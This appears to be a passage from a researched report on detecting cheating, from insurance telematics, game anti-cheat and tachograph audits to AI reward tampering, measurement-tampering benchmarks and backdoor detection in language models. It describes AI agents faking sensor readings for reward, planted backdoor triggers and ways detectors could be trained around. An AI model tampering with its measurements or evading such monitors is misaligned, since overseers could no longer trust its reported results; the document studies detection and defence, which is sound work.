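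These were ordinary trips, so they offer little evidence about customers who set out to deceive the app. A driver might, for example, hand the phone to someone in the back seat to make a risky journey look like a passenger's. Passing off a bus ride as one's own driving, a trick Insurance Times mentions, should be harder. According to *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents*, the same app also predicts whether a trip was by car, bus or train, and scores each trip from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the phone's owner was driving.

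Detecting a phone left in a careful relative's car calls for driver identification, because the car journey itself is real. In CMT's patent application *Using Telematics Data to Identify a Type of a Trip*, Park describes comparing a new trip with a person's earlier ones. The claims cover speed, acceleration and braking above set thresholds, and phone use during the trip. This comparison could expose a customer who starts cheating after several honest months. But if the customer leaves the phone with the relative from the first day, the relative's habits would become the model's baseline, and even an honest trip might then look suspicious.

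Some cheats produce no reading at all. A customer can switch off the phone, remove the app, cut its network connection or withdraw its permission to use the sensors. A patent application, *System and Method For Preventing Fraud in the Capture of Trip Telemetry* (2023), turns this silence into evidence:

1. A server sends the phone a "heartbeat" signal at regular intervals, for example every hour, to wake the app.
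2. A working app replies with its sensor data, its permissions and its battery level.
3. The server logs every missing or partial reply, such as one with a battery level but no location.
4. It compares the gaps with the times when this customer usually drives, and with other customers' gaps.
5. If the pattern looks deliberate, it raises an alert, and the insurer may assume that the customer was driving during the gaps.

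One missing reply proves little, since batteries run out and car parks block signals. But a phone that stops replying at 8 a.m. every weekday and resumes half an hour later is hard to explain innocently. A patent application shows only that someone has designed a method, not that it works or that an insurer uses it.

### Drivers and players who look too good

An anomaly model can also use the fact that faked data often looks better than honest data. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Method and System to Determine Auto Insurance Risk*, an IBM patent, imagine a device that sends an insurer prerecorded trips full of gentle braking and smooth cornering. Such a device would struggle to account for the day's weather and traffic. Their system therefore compares each driver's behaviour in bad conditions with that of other drivers in similar conditions. If someone drives much better than the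 others in heavy rain, the system reports the trips to an investigator.

The problem is that some people do drive much better than others in heavy rain. Huang and colleagues' design should help by also comparing the suspect with excellent drivers in the same conditions, but it still has to treat a record-breaking driver as a possible fraud.

Game companies can have trouble telling their best players from cheats. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (2026) describes an earlier system that used two classifiers. The first separated cheats and excellent players from everybody else, and the second separated the cheats from the excellent players. The reported false positive rate was 0.7%. The second classifier needs examples of players known to be both excellent and honest, which a game with millions of matches can supply.

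*XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) reports unusually full results for a detector of this kind. The detector looks for software that helps players aim or shows them where their opponents are. Its only input is the player's vertical and horizontal viewing angles, which every shooting game records. Each time a player kills an opponent, the system extracts the data from a short period around the kill and reconstructs the path of the player's aim across the screen. A neural network then examines the aim's speed, acceleration and changes of direction.

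The system uses eliminations because a cheat can't avoid them without losing the advantage of cheating, though it could fire random shots to fill the record with misleading data. The system also runs on the game company's servers after the match, so software on the player's computer can't alter it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Counter-Strike 2, with 5,486 players and nearly 32,000 aiming paths from real matches. At best it caught 90.7% of cheats, with a false positive rate of 4.1%. A person must check the evidence before a ban, which can take hours of watching replays, so the system also marks the moments and features that led to each flag.

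Calculating both rates requires knowing who cheated, and the labels in such datasets contain errors. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) describes a review of 60 cases in which another detector, HAWK, had flagged a player whom the game platform had labelled honest. Three expert players found 27 of the 60 highly suspicious. Twelve of the 27 seemed to be using software to aim or to see through walls, and the platform confirmed that they were cheating and banned them. The other 15 appeared to have let a stronger player use their account.

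At least a fifth of that sample of "false positives" were therefore real cheats, and the detector was better than its false positive rate suggested. But if a cheat fools both the detector and whoever labelled the data, the cheat is counted as a correctly recognised honest player, and the published detection rate is too high.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

The detectors above learned from cheating that happened to occur. In *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015) instead paid 14 volunteers to invent ways to cheat. The volunteers wore a phone with an app that classified them as walking or sitting, and they tried to fool it.

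Each volunteer first walked and sat normally for five minutes each, and the researchers trained the classifier on this data. The classifier used 260 features of the phone's acceleration and rotation, calculated over four-second windows, and 200 decision trees that voted on the activity. The volunteers then had to make the app detect walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. The phone beeped whenever it recognised the true activity, so they knew at once whether a trick was working.

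A trial lasted up to five minutes, and the classifier produced one verdict per second. A volunteer who fooled the classifier more than half the time earned $2. The researchers then added the faked data to the training set, retrained the classifier and asked the volunteer to try again. The experiment ended when the volunteer failed or after ten rounds.

Four of the 14 volunteers never managed to fool the app. The other ten succeeded in one to three rounds, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract mentions five. Most volunteers started with a success rate above 95%, which fell with each retraining. They imitated walking by shaking the phone back and forth, drawing circles with it, swinging it as a walker's arm would, or putting it in a pocket and moving their legs. Most imitated sitting by walking very smoothly. The volunteers changed tactics between rounds, so the researchers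 collected a variety of fakes.

The more important test was whether examples of one person's faked activity help detect another person's. Saeb and colleagues trained new classifiers on data from some of the volunteers and tested them on faked activity by people who were not in the training data. They gave each classifier the same amount of training data, so that those trained with faked examples would not benefit from having more.

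| Volunteers in the training data | Accuracy without faked examples | Accuracy with faked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 38% | about 59% |
| 13 | about 47% | about 84% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training on more honest walking and sitting did not raise the classifier's accuracy on faked activity above that level, because the volunteers had chosen their movements to defeat such a classifier. Adding faked examples to the training data did, without noticeably reducing accuracy on normal activity. The abstract reports an increase from 38% to 84%, but part of that increase comes from training on 13 people instead of one. With 13 people in both cases, the faked examples added 37 percentage points.

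An accuracy of 84% would still let an insurance customer fake a lot of walking while seated. Even the best classifier reported walking for about a quarter of the time that seated people were faking it.

The experiment was also an easier test than real life, with 14 people, two activities and $2 at stake. A single failed trial ended a volunteer's participation, so nobody could learn from a failure and try a better method. Saeb and colleagues point out that they didn't test handing the phone to someone else, sticking it to a pet or putting it in a clothes dryer. A classifier trained on shaken phones might well accept data from a step counter attached to a dog as genuine.

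### Why half the flagged cases can be honest

When cheating is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest people than cheats. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 customers, of whom 1% cheat. Its detector catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It flags 95 cheats and 99 honest customers, so 51% of the people it flags are honest.

In general, if *b* is the share of cheats, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate,

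honest share of flagged cases = (1 − *b*) × *f* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, which the insurer usually doesn't know. With the same detector and 10,000 customers:

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

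At *XGuardian*'s published rates, if one player in a hundred cheats, about 82% of flagged players would be honest, so a person has to watch the replays before a ban. Stoneridge's letter describes an extreme case in which all the known alarms were false.

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations. With a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the insurer flags 70 cheats and about 10 honest customers. Most of the people it accuses did cheat, but it misses 30 cheats instead of 5.

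The value of *b* changes as an agent trains. In the earlier example, the clumsy robot double-counted a parcel in 1% of attempts at the start and 54% after three rounds. The detector that catches 95% of double counts and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts would produce about as many false flags as true ones at the start, when stopping the behaviour would be easiest. After three rounds, fewer than 1% of its flags would be false, but the robot would have been learning from double counts throughout.

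### Faked examples for a learning agent

The cheats in all these cases were people. What follows for a learning agent is therefore an inference, with no direct test behind it.

Designers could collect faked examples more easily than insurers do. They could reuse the scripted cheats from a release test like Ghosh's, in which the warehouse robot leans on the scale or shelves a brick. They could also repeat Saeb and colleagues' experiment with a second robot in place of the volunteers. This robot would earn its reward by getting points without shelving parcels, the designers would retrain the detector on its successes, and the robot would try again. A simulator could run thousands of these rounds, and its records would label every attempt correctly. Copies of the robot saved during a training run that went wrong would supply more examples.

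Honest examples may be harder to get, because the detector needs a trusted set of examples in which the overseers know that no tampering took place. If the designers use last month's shifts, any tampering that nobody noticed goes into the data as normal behaviour. This can easily happen even where people are actively looking for cheats, as it did with the twelve cheats whom the game platform had labelled honest.

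If the faked examples all come from a simulator and the honest ones all come from the real warehouse, a classifier can score perfectly by telling simulated images from real ones, without learning anything about tampering. The designers would need both kinds of example from both places, which means having a real robot tamper with the sensors at least some of the time while someone counts the parcels.

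The agent could also find a trick that resembles none of the examples. Saeb and colleagues' method worked across people partly because people have similar bodies, carry their phones in a hand or a pocket, and mostly thought of the same trick, shaking the phone. A robot arm can hold a parcel still at an odd angle for an hour, or vibrate at a frequency that makes the scale misread, and nobody may think to include such tricks in the training data.

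The agent also makes far more attempts than the volunteers. A detector that misses one attempt in 500 at some trick would look excellent in an experiment with 14 volunteers. In a training run of 5,040 attempts like Luo and colleagues', it could miss about ten, and the agent would be rewarded for each one. If the designers also use the detector's verdict to set the reward, training favours the tricks that the detector misses.

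Designers could instead train a model on honest behaviour alone and flag whatever looks unfamiliar. Such a model could catch tampering that nobody had imagined, but it would also flag improvements. Suppose the robot learns to push two parcels onto the shelf with one sweep of its arm, and shelves 140 in a shift instead of 80. The model would flag this because the movements resemble nothing in its training data and the score is unusually high, even though the robot is doing what the designers wanted, faster than they thought possible.

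Game companies use a second classifier for excellent players, but that doesn't help much here. It requires known examples of honest excellence, and none exist when a robot first invents the double sweep. Strava can at least compare a run with the speeds of the best human runners. Reinforcement learning is useful partly because it finds solutions that people haven't thought of, so a limit based on past performance would penalise the results that justify using it.

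Even limits based on physics, which look safer, can depend on assumptions about how the robot does the job. If the arm needs at least 12 seconds to fetch a parcel and can hold only one, the designers might conclude that two points 4 seconds apart can't come from two parcels. That rule would catch the crudest double counting, but it would also flag the double sweep, which shelves two parcels at once without the arm holding either. A cheating robot could also learn to wait 12 seconds before passing the parcel across the scale again, just as the lorry driver could learn to stop before removing the magnet. A robot that drops most of its parcels would still benefit from cheating this way, despite the wait.

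The designers can record almost everything the robot does, whereas an insurer sees a phone's motion and has to guess who is holding it. The robot's controller can log every joint angle, motor current and command, and the designers can store the log where the robot can't change it. *XGuardian*'s method of looking at a short window around each elimination would carry over well, because the robot can't earn a point without a scoring event. Even if the robot fills its shift with meaningless movements, the detector can examine the seconds before each scoring event. A double sweep and a double count would both look strange in those seconds, and the quickest way to tell them apart would be to count the parcels on the shelf.

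## Detecting tampering from the AI model's internal representations

The designers of an AI system can read every number in its neural network, and those numbers may differ between an honest success and a trick even when the movements and sensor readings don't. This could help them tell a double sweep from a double count, which can look equally strange from outside. An insurer reviewing an odd trip, by contrast, can study only the trip because it can't look inside the driver's head.

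The designers could train a network to predict the camera and scale readings from the robot's planned movements. If some shifts contain tricks, the network may have to work out what will really happen on the shelf to predict well. Its internal numbers would then differ between a good reading caused by a parcel and one caused by a trick. The designers would still have to find that difference among many unlabelled numbers.

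### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, set out the problem in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. A network predicts what the camera would show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan with the best predicted picture. One plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. The predicted pictures look the same, although the network may have had to represent the theft to predict the photograph.

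Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a network to reveal information of this kind, which it uses internally but doesn't output. Training it to answer "Is the diamond there?" on examples that people have checked may not work, because in all those examples the right answer is also what a person watching the camera would believe. The network could learn to report the person's belief, and it would then answer "yes" after the theft.

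Asking a model whether tampering has occurred may not work either. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were still writing them. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model rates a piece of text, rose after the change in all 19, yet almost none of the models reported any tampering. When a model did mention the oddity, it gave an innocent cause, such as a typo or a joke. The experiment involved edited text and no sensors, but it shows that tampering can measurably affect a model's probabilities without the model reporting it.

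ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* proposes looking at how the network arrives at a prediction. Normally, it predicts that several sensors will agree because they all observe the same diamond. After tampering, it predicts that they will agree because someone has faked consistent readings. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a network produced in an unusual way, without requiring anyone to understand every step. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) frames the question as whether a network earned a high reward on one input for the usual reasons.

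### Real and fake positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into a test with four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Example of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" change a list that starts with a diamond | Three checks on the list | The diamond is gone, but all three checks pass |
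| Generated stories | A story about an AI that has to earn a set profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | The AI earns too little and forges all three |
| Text properties | A text, with rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other rules add all three, although the main rule doesn't apply |
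| Function correctness | A function and its test cases | Whether each test passes | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Each dataset has a trusted set, whose measurements are all known to be right, and a larger, harder untrusted set, where some measurements are false but the detector's designers don't know which. Roger and colleagues have in mind an AI that people understand while it learns by imitating them, but whose behaviour becomes hard to follow as it later trains on rewards.

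If every measurement reports success, the example is a real positive when the outcome occurred and a fake positive when it didn't. A detector's score is

score = probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake positive.

Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The researchers wrote the vault tricks in these datasets by hand. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote the stories on request and supplied the auditor's findings. None of the examples therefore come from an AI that learned to tamper. More natural data is now available on outward behaviour. For example, METR (2025), which tests AI agents, compiled 10,919 labelled records of agents at work.

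### How one program fools three checks

In one program from the vault dataset, the vault is a list that holds a single diamond. The shine check passes if the highest shine in the list is 5, and the hardness check passes if the highest hardness is 5. The name check passes if the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. The table goes through the program line by line.

| Step | True contents | Shine | Hardness | Name |
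|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Protector makes the shine function always return 5 | Diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front | Rock, diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Protector makes the vault always print as if it held a diamond | Rock, diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Robber takes the last item | Rock | Pass | Pass | Pass |

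Altering the shine and name functions is an attack on the device, like the magnet on the gearbox sensor, because the altered functions no longer measure anything. The rock is a staged input, since the hardness function still works and measures the rock correctly.

If the protector had not put the rock in the vault, the robber would have left the vault empty, and the hardness check would have failed while the shine and name checks passed. This kind of botched tampering is valuable because the designers can recognise it without knowing where the diamond is.

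### How the detectors learn without labelled fakes

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Most of their detectors then add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are those numbers at one point in the network, the probe calculates

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*,

and training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The techniques differ mainly in which examples they train on.

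The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains a language model further on the trusted set to recognise success. A variant trains only a probe on that set and leaves the measurement predictor unchanged. Both can go wrong in the same way as the question about the diamond. In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" are always true together, so the detector may learn to recognise either.

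The inconsistency probe is trained on trusted examples, in which nobody tampered, and on untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which probably involve failed tampering. The designers then apply it to examples in which every measurement indicates success. They assume that successful tampering leaves traces in the network similar to those of failed tampering.

Another probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake successes. If the fakes are less like the trusted examples than the real successes are, the probe will give them a higher probability of being untrusted.

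Probing after concept erasure removes the misleading information before training the probe. A toy network with only two internal numbers illustrates the idea. Let *x* be 1 if all the measurements report success and *y* be 1 if the diamond is there, and let both be 0 otherwise. The technique compares the average internal numbers of untrusted examples that passed every measurement with those of the rest, and erases everything along the line between the two averages. If a share *r* of the untrusted positives are real, what remains, apart from a scaling factor, is

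*y* − *r* × *x*.

In the vault data, four in five untrusted positives are real, so *r* is 0.8.

| Example | *x* | *y* | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fake positive | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

From the trusted set, which contains no fakes, the probe learns that 0.2 means success and 0 means failure, so it treats higher values as better and ranks the fake positive last. If only one positive in five were real, the real positives would have a value of 0.8 and the probe could separate them from failures more easily. Although a real network is much messier than this toy example, the result fits a finding by Roger and colleagues that the technique overtakes both the inconsistency probe and the departure probe when fakes are common.

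Exclusion fine-tuning changes the predictor itself. The predictor has one output for each measurement and a combined output for whether all of them will report success. The researchers trained the individual outputs on every example but left untrusted positives out of the combined output's training. The combined output was never trained to predict success for a fake positive, so it might come to depend on the network's representation of the diamond and not on the tampering. A simpler version, which left out untrusted positives altogether, scored 0.90 on the vault data against 0.89 for the full technique. The extra training on individual measurements was probably not why the technique worked.

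### How well the detectors worked

On the vault data, the inconsistency probe scored 0.93 and the departure probe 0.91, using a model with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). As a ceiling, Roger and colleagues used a probe trained on the true answers, which real designers wouldn't have. They write in the results that no technique comes close to this ceiling, but in the discussion that some almost match it. Since no score can exceed 1, the inconsistency probe was at most 0.07 below the ceiling.

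In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran two of the four tests. The inconsistency probe scored 0.985 on the vault data and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 2023 scores they quote of 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random differences in training the predictor caused the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If they are right, a designer who trains one predictor can't be sure how good the resulting detector will be.

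These scores look high, but designers also have to choose a threshold. Suppose they want to catch 95% of fake positives, and suppose the detector's outputs for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. The share of honest successes they would have to throw away is then:

| Score | Test | Honest successes thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Stories, 2023 | about 55% |
| 0.95 | Vault, 2023 | about 25% |
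| 0.961 | Stories, 2025 | about 20% |
| 0.985 | Vault, 2025 | about 8% |

An insurer couldn't reject a quarter of its honest claims, but for a training process the loss would mostly mean slower learning.

Designers would also need to set the threshold without knowing which positives are fake. Roger and colleagues tried this on the vault data by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and treating the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to miss 5% of fakes, and missed 3.8% with the inconsistency probe and 3.5% with the departure probe. They expect real data to be harder, because different kinds of tampering may form several clusters.

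The detectors also worked about as well on vault programs with tricks that the researchers had left out of training. But the same people wrote both sets of tricks, and an agent might invent tricks unlike either.

On the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, and none of the techniques came close to it in 2023. Probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The inconsistency probe did best of the techniques, but it failed on a version in which each story stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It apparently learned to detect evidence that the auditor would see, and successful tampering leaves no such evidence. Training the whole model to look for inconsistencies, instead of only a probe, raised some scores on that version to between 0.90 and 0.95.

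On the text properties dataset, the inconsistency probe beat the simple methods but stayed well below the ceiling. No technique beat the simple methods on the function correctness dataset. The models also predicted the measurements less accurately in these two datasets, so their internal representations may have held less useful information.

Measurements there also often disagree without any tampering, because a function with an ordinary bug can pass some tests and fail others. The inconsistency probe therefore learns to recognise ordinary bugs. The technique needs measurements that rarely disagree unless somebody has tampered with them.

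The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier.

### From 2024 to 2026

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE, a technique that doesn't rely on examples of tampering that partly failed. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted set and pushes them to disagree on some untrusted examples. One may learn to detect whether the checks pass, and the other whether the diamond is there. Without using any untrusted measurements, ACE scored within 0.01 of the inconsistency probe on the vault data and did somewhat worse on the stories. It could therefore help detect tampering by an agent so skilled that its attempts never partly fail.

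Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had less success with a wider range of tasks. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when a name like "Alice" appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when a name like "Bob" appeared. The detectors were trained on easy Alice questions, then tested on whether they could recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on hard Bob questions.

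One common detector measured how far the model's internal representation of a new question lay from the average for trusted examples, adjusting for how much those examples varied. On addition tasks, the best detectors separated the two kinds of answer perfectly in both models. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the best detectors scored only 0.76 in one model and 0.74 in the other. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

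They also found a flaw in the original version of the test, which used a single name for each kind of answer. A detector could do well by flagging any name other than Alice, without detecting the faulty rule. When they used 16 names for each kind, most tasks became harder.

A newer method avoids comparing internal numbers directly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples:

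1. They make many copies of the network, each with slightly different weights.
2. They record each copy's loss on every trusted example, which measures how poorly it predicts the right answer.
3. They record each copy's loss on the new input, using the original network's answer as the right one.
4. They calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples.

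In symbols, the basic score for an input *x* is

score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of correlation(loss on *z*, loss on *x*).

Suppose a network recognises aircraft by their wings, but an attacker has also trained it to answer "aircraft" whenever a chequered patch appears. Small changes to the parts of the network that recognise wings affect its output on all ordinary aircraft pictures together, but have much less effect on pictures with the patch. A low correlation between the effects on a new picture and the effects on ordinary aircraft pictures therefore suggests that the network reached its answer for the new picture in an unusual way.

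Such a planted trigger is called a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues' method scored at least 0.98 in every test on language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, where guessing would again score 0.5. One backdoor made the model hostile whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this backdoor, while the distance-from-average detector scored 0.55.

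In another test, the researchers trained the model to make its internal numbers look the same with and without the trigger. The distance-from-average detector scored 0.66, while the new method scored 1.00 after rounding. But that training targeted detectors that read the internal numbers, so the result doesn't show that the new method would still work after training aimed at its own score.

The method takes more computation than reading the internal numbers once, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases flagged by a detector that needs less. It also needs a trusted set in which the network reached its answers by normal means, which is harder to guarantee than correct answers. They report that performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contains the trigger.

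*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only how much two inputs have in common.

None of these studies tested tampering with a physical sensor. Keenan and colleagues used photographs, including pictures of traffic signs, but the benchmark's triggers were changes to image files. The models that the detectors examined also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The evidence supports only the claim that planted tricks can leave detectable traces in small and medium-sized networks.

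### Tampering that leaves no usable trace

ARC considers a more fundamental way for detection to fail, in which a network predicts the results of tampering correctly but contains nothing that could practically separate tampering from success. Its example comes from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a smaller number *a* and asking whether

*a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*.

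Every prime passes. For example, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

In the analogy, passing the primality test is a good sensor reading, a prime is a diamond in the vault, and a Carmichael number is successful tampering. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, but the calculation doesn't show which reason applied. Mathematicians didn't find better tests until the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a network that predicts readings well but has no way to tell a real diamond from tampering. No probe could then detect the tampering, and training the network to be honest wouldn't help it report the tampering.

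ARC had no proven example of two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient method can distinguish. Even so, the post's author guessed that there was only about a 20% chance of a general theorem strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One fallback is to make tampering harder than the intended task by using many redundant sensors and paying people to attack them. Another is to make the sensors so hard to fool that no agent could do it by accident, and then look inside the network for signs that it is planning to tamper.

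### A predictor for the warehouse

The warehouse designers could build a trusted set from shifts in which people counted every parcel by hand. For the inconsistency probe, they would collect attempts in which the camera read a label but the scale registered no weight. Glare on a label could also make the two sensors disagree, so the designers would have to remove such cases or the probe would learn to detect glare instead of tampering.

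They would also need to choose what the network predicts. Training it to predict only the camera and scale readings would do little to make it represent how many parcels are on the shelf. Training it to predict the final weighing as well would make it more likely to represent that number, and training it to predict what the packer at the dispatch desk finds would make it more likely to represent what is inside each carton.

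The greater uncertainty is how well the detector would work once it affects training. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, and nothing in their tests rewarded a program for escaping detection. If the probe reads the robot's own network, training may change that network in ways that hide tampering from the probe. The designers could instead read a separate predictor that the robot's reward doesn't train. The reward then couldn't shape the predictor's internal numbers, but the robot could still learn movements that the predictor misjudges. If the detector failed in either way, its scores would still look reassuring, and the designers would find out only by opening some of the cartons themselves.

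## Random and targeted audits

An audit is a separate, more expensive check of what really happened in some of the cases, such as opening some of the cartons. It doesn't depend on the sensor readings. The robot can prepare the label, the weight and even the movements that a detector will examine, but it can't single out the carton a person will open and prepare it if it doesn't know which one that is.

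### Watching the lorry instead of the tachograph

The simplest way to audit a tachograph is to watch how the lorry moves. Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) describes a British case in which a lorry drove into a check site while its tachograph recorded no driving. The officers found a magnet at the gearbox. *Innenministerium zieht Bilanz* (2025), from the Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt, describes a German case in which a lorry attracted attention by overtaking another on the motorway. The check showed that someone had altered its tachograph to record less than its true speed.

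European law requires inspectors to look for such devices at the roadside and at company premises. The European Union also expects them to have software that verifies the signature on tachograph data and produces a detailed speed profile before they inspect the recorder.

Stopping a lorry takes time, so newer tachographs help officers choose which ones to stop. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* requires the tachograph to answer a short-range radio request from the authorities while the lorry is moving. The reply includes the latest attempted security breach, the longest power cut, sensor faults, motion conflicts, driving without a valid card and the dates of the last two calibrations. It also includes the speed the tachograph is recording. If a lorry passes at motorway speed but transmits a speed of zero, the officer has a good reason to stop it.

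The manufacturer Continental describes its remote tachograph reader in the European Labour Authority's *DSRC-RP Technology for Remote Enforcement of Smart Tachograph* (2025). Officers mount the antenna on a tripod, where it can read lorries up to 40 metres away, or on the roof of a patrol car that overtakes them. The software marks each item green or red and sounds an alarm for red. A traffic police commander in Florence, quoted by trans.info, says his officers now analyse dozens of vehicles in the time they once needed to check one. Continental had no figures on how well this works, but officers told it that they found more serious offences in lorries they stopped after a scan.

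The regulation treats the radio reply as grounds for an inspection and forbids automatic fines based on it. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests manipulation or misuse.

A stop can also cover earlier journeys. DVSA's *Historical drivers' hours offences* (2019), from Britain's vehicle standards agency, explains that since March 2018 examiners have been able to fine a driver up to £300 for each of up to five offences from the previous 28 days. Previously they could fine only offences still in progress and had to go to court over the rest. If a driver has a 1% chance of being stopped on any day, the chance of at least one stop in the 28 days after an offence is

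1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25%.

This helps only if the offence is visible in the data. If a driver used a magnet last week and has since removed it, the record may show only rest.

Inspectors at a company's premises have more time to compare records. *Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud*, a British government notice, describes a 2026 case that began with a tip-off about drivers at a Somerset haulier using a second card. DVSA analysed the vehicle's data, and the director admitted driving on a former employee's card after first denying it.

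Audits can produce false positives, in which an honest operator fails. A lorry's annual test, for example, includes an inspection of its tachograph seals. DVSA's *Approved tachograph centre special notice 02-25* (2025) reports that numerous vehicles failed as "not properly sealed" soon after a calibration. In many cases, the workshop had left a twist-off tab attached to the gearbox seal.

### What inspectors find

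The European Union requires its members to check at least 3% of drivers' working days. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) puts the average for 2021 and 2022 at 4.7%, or 111.7 million working days, although six countries missed the minimum. The totals imply that a roadside check covered about 19 days of records per driver, and a check at company premises about 67.

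Inspectors found 2.11 offences per 100 working days at the roadside and 3.81 at premises, so the Commission concludes that premises checks are more efficient. That may be true for offences in general, but most of the offences concerned breaks, rest, driving time and missing records. Only 12% concerned the recording equipment, and that category includes ordinary malfunctions. A magnet in use is easiest to find while the lorry is on the road, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of check finds tampering better.

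Rates per vehicle depend heavily on how officers choose which vehicles to stop. DVSA's *Commercial vehicle fleet compliance checks, 2020 to 2022* (2024) covers lorries that examiners chose at random. Other figures come from police operations, such as one in South Yorkshire reported by trans.info, and from a European week of action covered in the European Labour Authority's *556 vehicles inspected during ELA action week on road transport* (2026).

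| Lorries checked | How officers chose them | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British lorries, 2020–22 | At random | Any serious traffic offence | 10% |
| Foreign lorries in Britain, 2020–22 | At random | Any serious traffic offence | 21.5% |
| 100 drivers in South Yorkshire | Police operation | Excess hours or tachograph manipulation | 31% |
| 556 vehicles across Europe, May 2026 | Mostly roadside checks at key transport hubs | Any breach of the rules checked | About half |
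| Foreign lorries in England, early 2010 | Targeted | Magnets | 30% |

None of these figures gives the share of all lorries with a falsified sensor, because the two random samples cover every kind of serious offence and the magnet figure comes from suspects. An older figure is closer to that share, but its origin is less clear. *The tachograph*, from the Italian chamber of commerce Camera di Commercio della Maremma e del Tirreno, reports that checks in 2002 on a million vehicles, which still had paper discs, found about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds.

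Penalties vary even more than hit rates. The driver at the British check site had to pay £200, including a £100 fine, costs and a surcharge. Earlier the same year, a court jailed another driver for 16 weeks for using a magnet and driving dangerously, after officers noticed the lorry doing 80 mph. In November 2026, Danish police fined a driver 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) for an illegal tachograph and 16 trips without a driver card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

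### Claims, replays and weigh-ins

For a motor insurer, a claim works as an audit whose timing the customer usually doesn't choose. A crash leaves a damaged car at a known place and time, often with witnesses, and the insurer can compare this with the trip record. If the customer's phone was in a careful relative's car, the record won't show the journey or the impact. In Britain, if a customer obtained a policy through deliberate misrepresentation, the insurer can cancel it from the start and refuse every claim on it. A driver who saved a few hundred pounds this way could owe the full cost of the crash.

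Most customers make no claim in a given year, so insurers don't audit them for cheating. Health insurers have more trouble detecting cheating, because an illness reveals almost nothing about whether last year's steps were real. Discovery, whose members waved their arms in bed to earn points, appeals to their pride, saying it will make their reward coffees taste better. Discovery mentions no checks or penalties on its page.

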